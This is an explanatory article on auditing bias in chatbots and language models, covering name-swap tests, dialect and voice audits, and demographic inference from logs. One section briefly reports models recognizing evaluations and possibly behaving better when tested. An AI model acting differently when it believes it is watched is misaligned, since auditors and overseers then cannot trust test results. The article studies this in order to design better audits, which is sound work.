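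A counterfactual test detects disparate treatment, but it cannot measure the total disparity between groups. A model that rejects every home loan under $60,000 would pass any test that changes only the applicant's name, even if one group applies for small loans more often. For a US lender, a counterfactual test can qualify for the self-test privilege.

### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to ChatGPT. It defines first-person fairness as fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to people an institution might use it to judge. ChatGPT can store a user's name from an earlier conversation, and at the time of the study it had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

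The researchers took the first messages from real chats and generated new responses to each one with different names stored for the user. The names suggested two genders and four racial or ethnic groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. A second model, GPT-4o, compared the responses, so people had to read fewer private chats.

One public example is the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects 5% of the time when the stored name was Anthony and about half the time when it was Ashley.

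The researchers used GPT-4o to score such differences. They showed it two responses without revealing which name had produced which, and had it rate whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. They had it rate each pair in both orders, in case its ratings depended on which response came first. In an earlier version, they had revealed which response went to which group. GPT-4o then labeled almost any difference harmful, and often did so again when they swapped the groups.

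The harmful-stereotype score subtracts the rate of reversed stereotypes:

$$\text{score}=P(\text{pair fits the stereotype})-P(\text{pair fits the reverse})$$

Suppose GPT-4o flags every pair in which one person gets education projects and the other gets engineering projects. With a rate of 50% for Ashley and 5% for Anthony, the score is

$$0.50\times0.95-0.50\times0.05=0.45$$

If both names produced education projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype by chance and a quarter would fit the reverse. The score subtracts the second share from the first, like 50 minus 30 in the loan example, so it would be zero. With only two kinds of response, the score equals the difference in how often the two groups receive one of them, here 50% minus 5%.

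OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), reports harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to around 1% in some domains on older models. For GPT-4o-mini, which was widely used at the time, the gender-stereotype rate was well under 1% in all nine domains, including employment, health and law. Story writing had the highest rate of any task.

These averages can hide a concentrated problem. If one task in 100 had a score of 10% and the others had zero, the average would still be 0.1%. A low rate can also affect many people. If a chatbot has 100 million chats a day and a stored name in 15% of them, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 15,000 chats a day.

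GPT-4o rated GPT-4o-mini's responses to 100,000 random chats on nine quality criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences by gender or race. They did find small differences in style. GPT-4o rated responses to female names as more layman-friendly in 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. With 100,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 0.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But human raters agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about features such as simple language, so it is unclear whether users would notice.

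### How far to trust the model that does the rating

Eloundou and colleagues checked the stereotype ratings against those of paid volunteers, using prompts from public datasets. They also tried other models as raters, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

| Groups compared | GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings | GPT-4o and humans agree on direction | Llama's correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
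| Female and male | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 |

The gender results are therefore the most reliable. GPT-4o detected fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes, but it may have been worse at recognizing them. A low score for Hispanic names is especially weak evidence that stereotypes were rare.

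The researchers concluded that rating models from other companies did not agree substantially better with people. That is true of the first three comparisons, but for Hispanic and White names, Llama's correlation with human ratings was twice as high as GPT-4o's. An auditor should compare several rating models with human raters for each pair of groups, and choose one before seeing the audit results. The human sample should also be larger than the 50 pairs of responses used here for gender.

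Outsiders cannot reproduce the results on private chats, but they can repeat the method on the public prompts because OpenAI published the instructions needed to simulate a stored name.

### Results for newer models

The study's results date from 2024 and cover models that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI now includes a harder version of the test in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The user begins with a message such as "Hi, I'm Ashley", the model greets them, and the user then asks for something like a fairytale. The test uses more than 600 prompts that often produced biased responses from GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o still rates the tested model's responses.

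In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports scores (lower is better) of 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI divided these scores by 10 because it considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary use. GPT-5.5's undivided score on the test prompts was therefore about 11%.

Even after the division, 1.1% is about ten times the overall rate reported in 2024. This doesn't mean the models have become more biased, because the prompts are different and dividing by 10 is only a rough adjustment. The four scores are also too close together to rank the models. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two.

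The choice of prompts probably makes newer models look better than they are. The test concentrates on GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses, so a newer model without those weaknesses would score well even if it had new ones. An auditor should add prompts drawn from the current model's traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) repeats the test but presents the scores only in a chart. Both cards describe a comparison of male and female names, so neither updates the figure for race.

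### When the model recommends a loan or an interview

A name can matter more when the model is judging the person. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) varied the applicant's race and credit score in real mortgage applications and asked language models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. In the early results, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a White applicant to have the same chance of approval. The gaps were largest for applicants with low scores. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap.

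That remedy may not work in other settings. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on hiring decisions. Simple instructions against bias had worked in earlier, artificial tests. But when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups even with those instructions. The gaps favored Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

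The two studies had opposite results for Black applicants, so an auditor should not assume which group a model will disadvantage. Karvonen and Marks also found that models could infer a candidate's group from details such as the college attended, so deleting names from résumés may not remove the bias.

A more selective cut-off can lower the adverse impact ratio even when the model's bias stays the same. Suppose a model's candidate scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a group B name lowers a candidate's score by 2 points. If the employer sets the cut-off so that half of group A gets an interview, 42% of group B does, and the ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths test. If the cut-off is raised so that only 10% of group A gets an interview, 6.9% of group B does, and the ratio falls to 0.69, which fails the test.

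An auditor should test the system as the audited organization uses it, with the same instructions, documents and cut-off. Cues to a person's identity should also appear where they would in the deployed system's inputs. A credit card lender's files contain names but usually not race, so a test that states the applicant's race could find a gap that never arises in practice, or miss a gap caused by names.

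### Dialect and voice

The way a person writes can also reveal their group. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes an audit that puts questions a customer might ask to a chatbot in different dialects and compares how well it answers. In African American English, for example, a speaker can leave out "is" and ask "this jacket machine washable?" The auditor only needs to be able to send the chatbot messages, so an ordinary user could run the test.

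An audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, found that it gave lower-quality responses to prompts in minoritized English dialects, and that typing errors made the problem worse. Response quality is closer to most users' experience than a stereotype score is, because a customer who gets no useful answer has received worse service whether or not the response contains a stereotype.

It is hard to change the dialect without changing the question. If the rewritten version loses a detail, a worse answer may be reasonable. Fluent speakers of the dialect should check that both versions ask for the same thing and that the rewritten one sounds natural. The auditor can also add a version in standard English with the same number of typing errors, to help separate the effect of dialect from that of unusual spelling.

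An auditor who tests a language model only with explicit mentions of race can miss bias against speakers of a dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked older language models to sentence a hypothetical murderer to life in prison or death, using only a sample of the person's speech. The models chose death for 28% of the African American English samples and 23% of the standard English ones. Yet when the researchers asked about Black people directly, the models' descriptions were much more positive.

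To test a system that takes spoken requests, the auditor can have different people read the same sentences. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial systems on recorded interviews. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. On identical phrases the error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers, so word choice did not explain the gap. These figures should not be applied to today's much newer systems. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o also compares voice-recognition accuracy between speaker groups.

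When a voice test finds a gap between groups, the auditor has to work out whether the system misrecognized some speakers' words, or recognized everyone's words but responded differently to how the speakers sounded. The auditor can submit an accurate transcript of each recording as text. If the gap disappears, the audio caused it, and checking the words the system recognized can show whether recognition errors were responsible. Recording quality also needs checking, since a group whose members used cheaper microphones could get worse results for that reason alone. Synthetic voices avoid that problem, but an artificial accent may not resemble the way anyone really speaks.

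### What else a name signals

Names can signal age and class as well as gender and race. Dorothy suggests an older woman and Jayden a young man, so a comparison of the two mixes gender with age. Parents' education and income also influence the names they choose. If an auditor compares Black-sounding names common in poor families with White-sounding names common in rich ones, some of the measured gap may be due to class. The auditor can address both problems by matching names by the years in which they were popular and, where birth records allow, by the mother's education. Names also identify race imperfectly, so the auditor should check which group people, or the model, associate with each name.

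Results can vary a lot between names that signal the same group. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers called back 2.2% of applicants named Aisha and 9.6% of those named Ebony, although both names signal a Black woman. Each name appeared on only about 200 résumés, so some of the difference was chance. Still, an auditor who had used only one of these names would have reached a very different conclusion from one who had used only the other.

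The margin of error has to allow for the choice of names. Suppose a model's true approval rate varies from name to name within each group, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With ten names per group, the margin from this source alone is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{10}+\frac{3^2}{10}}\approx2.6\text{ points}$$

Running another million applications under the same 20 names would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of names, but using 100 names per group would reduce it to 0.8 points. A result based on thousands of prompts but only four names is therefore much less precise than the number of prompts suggests.

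### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that used real coding tasks from the company's staff. In 9.6% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it was aware of being evaluated, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found that the rate reached 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting.

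Neither test concerned names, but the two rates give a sense of how much recognition could matter. If a model with a true gap of 5 points showed no gap whenever it recognized a test, the auditor would measure a gap of 4.5 points at the first rate and 2.5 at the second. The real effect could be larger, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, or smaller, because it may recognize a test without changing its answer.

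Models are less likely to recognize a test when the prompts are realistic. When OpenAI replayed real chats with GPT-5.6 Sol, it found very little reasoning about grading or monitoring, but it found considerably more in some artificial tests. Replaying a real request with a different stored name is therefore a better design than submitting two résumés side by side that are identical except for conspicuously Black and White names. The auditor should send each version in a separate session and, if the model's reasoning is available, also report the gap without the runs in which the model shows signs of recognizing the test.

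### What people ask

Name tests use the same request for every name, but people in different groups ask different questions and phrase them differently. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect disparities that arise from these differences.

Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of tax questions and 80% of questions about welfare benefits correctly, whatever the user's name. If 80% of group A's questions and 30% of group B's are about tax, and the rest are about benefits, the shares of correct answers are

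$$0.8\times95+0.2\times80=92\%\text{ for A},\qquad 0.3\times95+0.7\times80=84.5\%\text{ for B.}$$

Group B gets wrong answers almost twice as often, 15.5% of the time compared with 8%. A name test would find no gap, however many prompts it used and however well the names were chosen. Dialect tests capture some differences in phrasing, but the auditor still chooses the questions. Finding the 7.5-point gap requires data on what members of each group actually ask.

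## Measuring disparities among the real users of a language model

Chatbot providers have records of what people ask, but they seldom know which groups those people belong to. OpenAI says in *Signals individual data* (2026), a page of ChatGPT usage statistics, that it does not collect users' gender. Instead, it compares users with typically feminine first names to users with typically masculine ones, and it uses the ages that some people report. The statistics show which topics each group raises, but not how well ChatGPT answers.

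To compare answer quality across groups, an auditor has to infer each user's group from their chats, ask the user, or get the information from someone else.

### Inferring traits from chat logs

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how much a language model can infer about users from their conversations. They paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and state their age and country, and took gender from the records of the crowdwork platform that recruited them. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, first removed messages in which users stated a trait outright, such as being a single mother. It then guessed the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users from their remaining messages.

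They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of guesses that are correct with the share of each group's members correctly identified, and equals 1 for perfect guesses. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

| Group | Users | Share of labels correct | Share of the group found |
|---|---|---|---|
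| Women | 360 | 76% | 50% |
| Men | 697 | 79% | 89% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 60% | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 53% | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 36% | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% | 0% |
| Brazil | 205 | 98% | 81% |
| India | 456 | 88% | 95% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 99% | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 98% | 53% |

The country score probably overstates what a model can infer from style alone. A model can identify many Brazilians because they write in Portuguese. The filter's instructions also covered age, gender, family role, religion and background, but not places. The paper is unclear about whether the researchers removed place names before the guessing, so a question about schools in Lagos may have stayed in.

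The model's written explanations relied on stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, and fluent English as a sign of an American. These errors are as much of a problem for an auditor as BISG's tendency to miss Black applicants who live in wealthy areas, because the people the model misclassifies ask different questions from the rest of their group.

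Suppose a chatbot that stores first names oversimplifies its technical explanations for women, and gives bad answers to 14% of women's technical questions but only 6% of all other questions. Suppose also that the 165 women whom the model labeled as men are the only women who ask technical questions. Women then get bad answers about 10% of the time and men 6%. But an auditor who relied on the labels would find rates of 6% for "women" and 7.7% for "men", and would report that men are served worse.

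Studying only the users who state their group doesn't solve this. Gender was the main thing disclosed in fewer than one in 1,000 of the donated messages, and people who mention their gender may be asking about something where it matters.

Inference is much harder from a single conversation. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 individual conversations from PRISM, a panel of 1,500 people in 75 countries who had stated their traits. The model did better than always guessing the largest group for only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. In the donated histories, when the model reached a stable correct guess of gender or country, it typically needed only 5% of the history, or about 50 of the roughly 1,000 messages donors had sent on average. An auditor therefore needs far more than one conversation per person to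 make usable guesses.

### Why the inference is a privacy harm

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a rash or a loan has not agreed to have their religion guessed. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that ordinary conversations, combined with other disclosures, can reveal things that users do not expect. Zaman and Garimella showed that deleting names and explicit statements gives limited protection. They warn that companies and researchers share, publish and retain conversation logs, assuming that redaction has made them safe.

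Correct and incorrect guesses cause different harms. A young man who writes software is easy to identify and therefore to target with advertising. A Pakistani engineer whom the model mistakes for an American may get advice or offers meant for someone else. Some inferences may be too dangerous to attempt even for research. Zaman and Garimella, for example, asked their Indian participants about caste but did not have the model guess it.

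A file listing each user's probable religion or sexual orientation is much easier to steal, sell or subpoena than a hint buried in a long chat, even if the chatbot already infers such traits to personalize answers. An auditor should therefore prefer to ask people about their traits. Otherwise, the inference should stay on the provider's own systems, and the auditor should receive only group totals.

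### The chatbot answers the text that reveals the group

Even an accurate guess about group membership leaves a statistical problem. Suppose a bank's chatbot handled 1,000 conversations about sending money abroad and 1,000 about card payments. A model estimates from the topics and wording that non-native English speakers wrote 70% of the transfer conversations and 20% of the card conversations. Reviewers find bad answers in 12% of the transfer conversations and 6% of the card conversations.

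The expected totals are 900 conversations with non-native speakers and 1,100 with native speakers. The weighting estimator splits the 120 and 60 bad answers according to the group probabilities:

$$\frac{0.7\times120+0.2\times60}{900}-\frac{0.3\times120+0.8\times60}{1{,}100}=10.7\%-7.6\%\approx3\text{ points}$$

The regression estimator divides the 6-point difference in bad answers by the 50-point difference in group probability, which gives a gap of 12 points. If we make no assumptions, all 180 bad answers could have gone to non-native speakers (180/900, or 20%) or all to native speakers (180/1,100, or about 16%). The bounds on the gap are therefore about −16 and 20 points.

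The regression figure depends on the exclusion condition, which would require native speakers to get equally good answers about foreign transfers and card payments. That is implausible if transfers are the harder subject. Unlike a lender's software, which can ignore a surname, a chatbot has to use the message it is answering. When the proxy comes from that text, the exclusion condition necessarily fails, because the topic, vocabulary, grammar and length that help to reveal the writer's group also determine the answer.

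Neplenbroek and colleagues measured how strongly the topic of a conversation affects a model's answers. They added the same questions about salaries, benefits, law, politics and medical care to the end of conversations from PRISM and a second panel, and recorded the advice three models gave. Topic was generally the strongest predictor of the advice. For two PRISM users in the same group, the salaries that Google's Gemma model recommended differed by $1,483 on average if the users had discussed the same topic, and by $1,677 if they had discussed different ones. If the exclusion condition held, topic would not have affected the advice.

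Topic also varied by group. Younger people talked more about job hunting, and conversations about job hunting led to lower recommended salaries, so younger people received slightly lower recommendations. But topic explained only part of the influence of demographic traits, which typically fell by about 15% when the researchers included topic in their models.

The differences between groups were small. Where they were statistically significant, recommended salaries for the most distinct groups differed by $342 on average, while recommendations in individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. On yes-or-no questions, the largest group differences were about two questions in 50. These results are somewhat reassuring about the effect of earlier conversation on later advice. But every user got the same final questions, so the experiment could not detect gaps that arise because groups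 ask different things. It also did not assess whether the models' advice was good.

### Weighting by more of the text

The weighting estimator assumes that group makes no difference to the outcome once the proxy is known. This is easier to defend when the proxy is the text a user sends. If a chatbot receives only that text, two people who send exactly the same text have the same chance of a bad answer, whatever their groups. Weighting would then be correct if the group probabilities were calibrated and took account of everything in the text that affects the answer.

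The bank's 3-point estimate falls short of this because it treats all transfer conversations alike. Suppose the auditor also separates the conversations by grammar.

| Conversations | Number | Non-native speakers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers, non-standard grammar | 500 | 95% | 15% |
| Transfers, standard grammar | 500 | 45% | 9% |
| Cards, non-standard grammar | 200 | 60% | 12% |
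| Cards, standard grammar | 800 | 10% | 4.5% |

The totals for transfers and cards have not changed, but the weighting estimate rises from 3 points to 5.8. In the two-way split, some of the non-native speakers' bad answers had counted toward native speakers.

Adding more detail requires group probabilities that are accurate for every kind of text, and a model that identifies no users as over 45 cannot provide these without correction. The assumption also fails if the chatbot has information beyond the text, such as a stored name, or if what counts as "bad" depends on the reader, since two people can receive the same paragraph and only one may understand it.

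The 12-point regression figure can still serve as an upper bound. The true gap lies between 3 and 12 points if non-native speakers do no better than native speakers who raise the same topic, and if transfers produce at least as many bad answers as cards within each group. The second assumption needs checking for each trait. With gender, for example, a model may infer from hard technical questions that the user is a man. If women get worse answers, regression can then underestimate the gap, so its figure is no longer an upper bound.

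### Panels and donated logs

Members of a consenting panel report their own groups and can also say whether an answer solved their problem, which logs rarely show. But the panel leaves out everyone who would not join a paid study, and the organizers' instructions can remove the disparity the auditor is looking for. In PRISM, the organizers steered 4,898 of the 8,011 conversations toward values or controversial subjects. In the second panel that Neplenbroek and colleagues used, about three quarters of the English conversations began with a prompt the organizers supplied. If the bank's auditor had every panelist ask one question about transfers and one about cards, and only the topic affected quality, the gap would disappear because both groups would get bad answers 9% of the time.

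Having many conversations per person adds less than it seems to, because one person's conversations resemble each other. If 300 panelists each contribute 10 conversations, and the outcomes within a person have a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample is

$$\frac{3{,}000}{1+(10-1)\times0.2}\approx1{,}070$$

conversations. An auditor who treats all 3,000 as independent will report a margin of error that is much too small.

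Donated logs contain the questions people really asked, often over many months, but donors choose whether to take part and sometimes what to share. Zaman and Garimella describe their donors as younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than the populations of their countries. Zaman and Garimella also excluded people who had sent 10 messages or fewer. That was sensible for a study of inference, but an audit of answer quality with the same cutoff would miss users who got a few useless answers and left.

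Filtering can greatly shrink a donated sample. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how companion chatbots respond to users in distress. They collected 553 donated transcripts from the companion services Character.AI and Replika, but kept only 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's own life. They also followed 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. They left non-binary people out of comparisons by gender because there were too few, and they treat all their comparisons between kinds of users as exploratory. On the companion services, the content of a conversation affected the chatbots' responses more than the user's demographics did, which is further evidence against the exclusion condition for text.

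### Linked records and aggregate log analysis

Linking accounts to outside records avoids relying on volunteers. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that educated people in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. According to HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, an outside vendor held the data on jobs and demographics, and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned aggregates. Auditors could use a similar arrangement to compare the rate of bad answers by group. The comparison would leave out people whom the vendor could not match to an account and people missing from the vendor's records, who probably include many young people and recent immigrants.

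A provider can also have a model analyze the logs and release only summaries. *Clio* (2024) describes such a system, built by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The system finds patterns across millions of conversations without people having to read them. In a million conversations with Claude, it found that those in Japanese discussed elder care unusually often. An auditor could have a similar system rate answers and compare the ratings across languages, since the text shows which language a person is using.

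A user's language is a limited proxy for their group. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* assigns each user the language they write in most often, so a Nigerian who writes to ChatGPT mostly in English and a native English speaker in Ohio both count as English users.

The people left out of summaries may be the ones an audit most needs to include. Clio discards clusters with few conversations, for example fewer than 50, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such summaries. This protects privacy, but at that threshold a cluster of 40 badly answered conversations in a minority language would disappear. OpenAI (2026) also withholds figures for small groups from its usage statistics, adds random noise, and excludes users who declared an age under 18 or opted out of having their chats used for training. People who distrust the company are probably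 more likely to opt out.

An outside auditor can roughly estimate the disparity from published statistics on the topics each group asks about. The auditor tests how often the chatbot answers badly on each topic, then averages those rates for each group, weighted by the group's mix of topics. This is the weighting estimator with topic as the proxy, so it misses any difference between groups in how well the chatbot answers people who ask about the same topic.

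### What counts as a bad answer

Whether an answer is bad depends on the chatbot's task. Harvey and colleagues point out that refusing to answer a direct question is poor service from a shopping assistant but may be right for a tutor that should let students work out the solution. In their audit, Rufus gave the care instructions when asked in standard English whether a jacket was machine washable. When asked the same question in African American English, "this here jacket machine washable?", it gave links to other jackets.

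Most auditors can't have people grade 100,000 conversations, so they use a model as the judge, and it may handle some dialects badly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score answers during a language model's training. Their accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for African American English than for mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that models gave different sentiment labels to the African American English and mainstream English versions of the same text in 15% to 53% of pairs.

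A judge can make the same mistake as the chatbot. If it reads the jacket question as a request for shopping suggestions, it will rate the links as a good answer. Suppose 10% of answers to standard English and 16% of answers to the dialect are bad. Suppose also that the judge wrongly flags 5% of good answers in both groups, but catches 80% of the bad answers to standard English and only 40% of the bad answers to the dialect. It then flags 12.5% of all answers to standard English and 10.6% of all answers to the dialect, so the chatbot appears to serve dialect speakers better even though it gives them more bad answers.

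People who speak the dialect can grade a random sample from each group to correct this. If $c$ is the share of bad answers that the judge flags and $f$ is the share of good answers that it flags, then

$$\text{true rate of bad answers}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-f}{c-f}$$

For the dialect, (10.6 − 5)/(40 − 5) gives back 16%. The auditor has to estimate $c$ and $f$ separately for each group, and the margin of error should include the uncertainty in both.

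This check is needed even when overall agreement is good. Chu and colleagues used Google's Gemini to classify chatbot replies, and it agreed with each of two researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. Yet it found only about a third of the replies in which the chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere. If 20% of replies to one group and 10% of replies to another were of this kind, a classifier that caught 30% of them would yield rates of 6% and 3%, so the measured gap would be 3 percentage points instead of 10.

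### What providers and deployers can see

The provider supplies the model, and the deployer builds it into a product. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, but a bank whose chatbot runs on an outside company's model is only a deployer. The bank has customer records and can see whether someone called the helpline ten minutes after the chat. It also controls the chatbot's instructions and the documents the chatbot retrieves, either of which could cause a disparity. The provider can compare the model's behavior across many products and change how the model is trained, but may know nothing about the bank's customers.

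In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) divide the duties between model providers and deployers. They want providers to disclose which deployers use their models and to study how development decisions affect fairness later. They want deployers to disclose which groups their users belong to, what the system stores about users, how it personalizes answers, and what people use the system for. The demographic data could be shared only with auditors and public agencies, and Raman and colleagues recommend keeping its collection and analysis separate from other work. They acknowledge that collecting it can expose people such as noncitizens to surveillance, and that heavy reporting duties could favor the largest companies.

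The proposal does not define a fair result because that depends on the use, which is reasonable for a general-purpose model. But once a bank has chosen a task, it can define a bad answer, and it should report how the rate of bad answers differs between groups as well as describing its users.

Outsiders can test a chatbot by sending it messages, as Harvey and colleagues did, but this doesn't let them observe its real users. Company staff can see the real conversations but are less free to publish unfavorable findings. The pre-approved queries used in the ChatGPT study suggest a compromise in which outside auditors choose what to compare and the raw chats stay in place.

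### A procedure for a credible audit

The bank's chatbot can serve as the example for each step.

1. State the claim as a difference in one outcome between two groups. Here it could be that non-native English speakers get wrong or unusable answers more often than native speakers. A claim that the chatbot treats identical questions differently needs a name-swapping test instead.

2. Define the population, for instance every customer who opened a chat in September. That includes people who left after one message. Report how many conversations are missing because of opt-outs, deletions or minimum group sizes, and record the model version, because the result may not hold after an update.

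3. Get group labels by asking a random sample of those customers, preferably through an outside survey firm. With one conversation each from 300 people in each group, the margin of error is about 4.6 points. That can tell a gap of 3 points from one of 12, but not from zero. Detecting a true 3-point gap four times out of five would take about 1,450 people per group. Report the response rate, and follow up some of the people who did not reply.

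4. Write down the assumptions before calculating any gap. They should cover what counts as a bad answer, how well the judge performs for each group, and how people who replied may differ from those who did not. If the group probabilities come from the text, rule out regression as a point estimate.

5. Report the bounds before any single figure. For the original split by topic, that means −16 to 20 points without assumptions and 3 to 12 with the two assumptions about topic and group, each widened for sampling error. Then give the estimate from the survey, or use the replies to correct the weighting estimate for all 2,000 conversations.

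6. Give an outside auditor enough access to check the work. The auditor should draw the sample, regrade some of the answers, rerun the queries on the full logs and send test messages to the live chatbot. The bank can keep the raw conversations, but it should not be able to choose which ones the auditor examines or veto publication of the result.
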